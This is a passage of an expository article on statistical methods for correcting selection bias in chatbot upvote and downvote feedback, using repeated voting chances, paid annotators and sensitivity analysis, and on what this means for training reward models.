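Let e be the probability that a user upvotes a response they like, and f the probability that they upvote one they don't. Suppose a prominent button has e = 0.10 and f = 0.02, and a quiet one has e = 0.01 and f = 0. A response that 10% of users like gets an upvote rate of 0.028 under the prominent button, and dividing by e gives 0.28. A response that 25% like gets a rate of 0.0025 under the quiet button, and dividing by e gives 0.25, so the worse response ranks first. Subtracting f from the first response's upvote rate and dividing by e − f, which is 0.08, corrects its estimate to 0.10. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) finds that methods of this general type can be unbiased only when click rates are a linear function of relevance, so they can't handle every plausible kind of user behaviour.

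### Repeated chances to vote

Ecologists separate a species' presence from their chance of detecting it by visiting each site several times. The species is either there on every visit or absent on every visit, so a site with one sighting and one miss reveals a failed detection. The equivalent for a chatbot is to give the same user two separate chances to vote on one response. If the user's opinion stays the same and the two decisions are otherwise independent, the chance of two votes is η·e². The liking rate is then

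η = s²/s₂,

where s is the upvote rate at each chance and s₂ is the share of users who vote both times.

Asking two different users does not work in the same way, because each has their own opinion of the response. Two independent users both vote with probability s², so the formula would give a liking rate of 1 for every response. Several raters per response are useful if they all answer when asked, because the share of likes then estimates η. Extra volunteers only make the estimate of the product η·e more precise.

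Estimating the liking rate from two chances per user also requires a lot of data. If 500,000 users each get two chances to vote on A, only about 40 will vote twice, and the estimate will be roughly 0.80 ± 0.13. Differences between users cause a more serious error, which more data would not correct. Suppose everyone likes 80% of responses, but half of the users vote for 10% of what they like and the other half for 1%. Frequent voters produce most of the double votes, so the formula gives a liking rate of 0.48 instead of 0.80.

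### Paid annotators

Paying annotators to judge a random subset avoids refusals, since judging every response is their job. The estimate is again the share of responses they like. This assumes that annotators like responses at the same rate as users, which is more plausible when the question is whether a calculation is correct than whether a farewell is charming. Joachims and colleagues describe a related problem in search, where an expert has to guess the range of things that different users meant by the same query.

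A developer can check this by having annotators judge exchanges that users have also rated on request. If the two groups differ on average, the developer can remove the bias by adding that difference to the annotators' average over a much larger sample. The result is more precise than using the 400 user ratings alone only if annotators and users usually agree about individual exchanges. If the two groups have the same average, this gain in precision requires them to disagree less than 16% of the time on A and 24% on B. Two randomly chosen users with independent opinions would disagree about A 32% of the time, so annotators help only if they can tell from the transcript which exchanges went well.

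### Adding a downvote

A downvote button is easy to add and records some dislikes, but it introduces another unknown, d, the chance that a dissatisfied user votes down. The ambiguity that Morandi and Viswanathan describe in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* therefore applies to A and B too. If d is 0.02 for both kinds of response, the downvote rate is 0.004 for A and 0.012 for B. The reversed reading can still reproduce all four vote rates if d is 0.005 for A and 0.06 for B.

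A developer who assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote would estimate liking rates of 0.67 for A and 0.63 for B. These estimates are in the right order, which upvotes alone don't give, but the difference between them is far too small. The order would reverse if the ratio d/e were more than 1.2 times as high for B as for A.

In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the raw share of thumbs-up was off by as much as 43 percentage points when dissatisfied users could be up to 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. They suggest checking a correction against a small set of human-judged interactions. Such a set could supply the missing equation if the interactions were sampled at random.

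### Sensitivity analysis

A developer with no extra data can still report how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change a conclusion. The ranking of A and B would reverse if the propensity for B were more than 2.5 times the propensity for A, because 2.5 is the ratio of their upvote rates.

To judge whether that is likely, the developer can consider how much of B's lead could come from hidden differences between users. In the earlier example of frequent and rare voters, hidden tastes alone gave one of two equally popular responses 2.4 times as many upvotes as the other. An effect of that size could produce almost all of B's lead, and even a modest effect of the farewell on voting could account for the rest.

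The same approach makes an audit more informative when some users refuse to answer. With 60% of users answering, the worst-case ranges for A and B overlapped. But if liking a response multiplies a user's odds of answering by the same factor for both kinds of response, A stays ahead whatever the factor. The ranking reverses only if liking A multiplies the odds by more than about 10 while liking B divides them by as much. In the election survey, Li and colleagues estimated that having voted multiplied the odds of answering each invitation by 4.7, with an interval from 1.4 to 16. An effect of 10 is therefore conceivable, but effects that large in opposite directions for two kinds of chatbot response seem unlikely.

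Li and colleagues also relaxed their main assumption by letting the effect of voting on the odds of answering differ between the two invitations by a factor of up to 1.6. The turnout estimates did not change dramatically and stayed below the 86.2% found among people who answered.

A reward model's developer could use such thresholds to decide which comparisons to trust, for example by training only on pairs of answers whose upvote rates differ by at least a factor of three. This would remove many errors but also discard most comparisons between similar answers to the same prompt, which policy training relies on.
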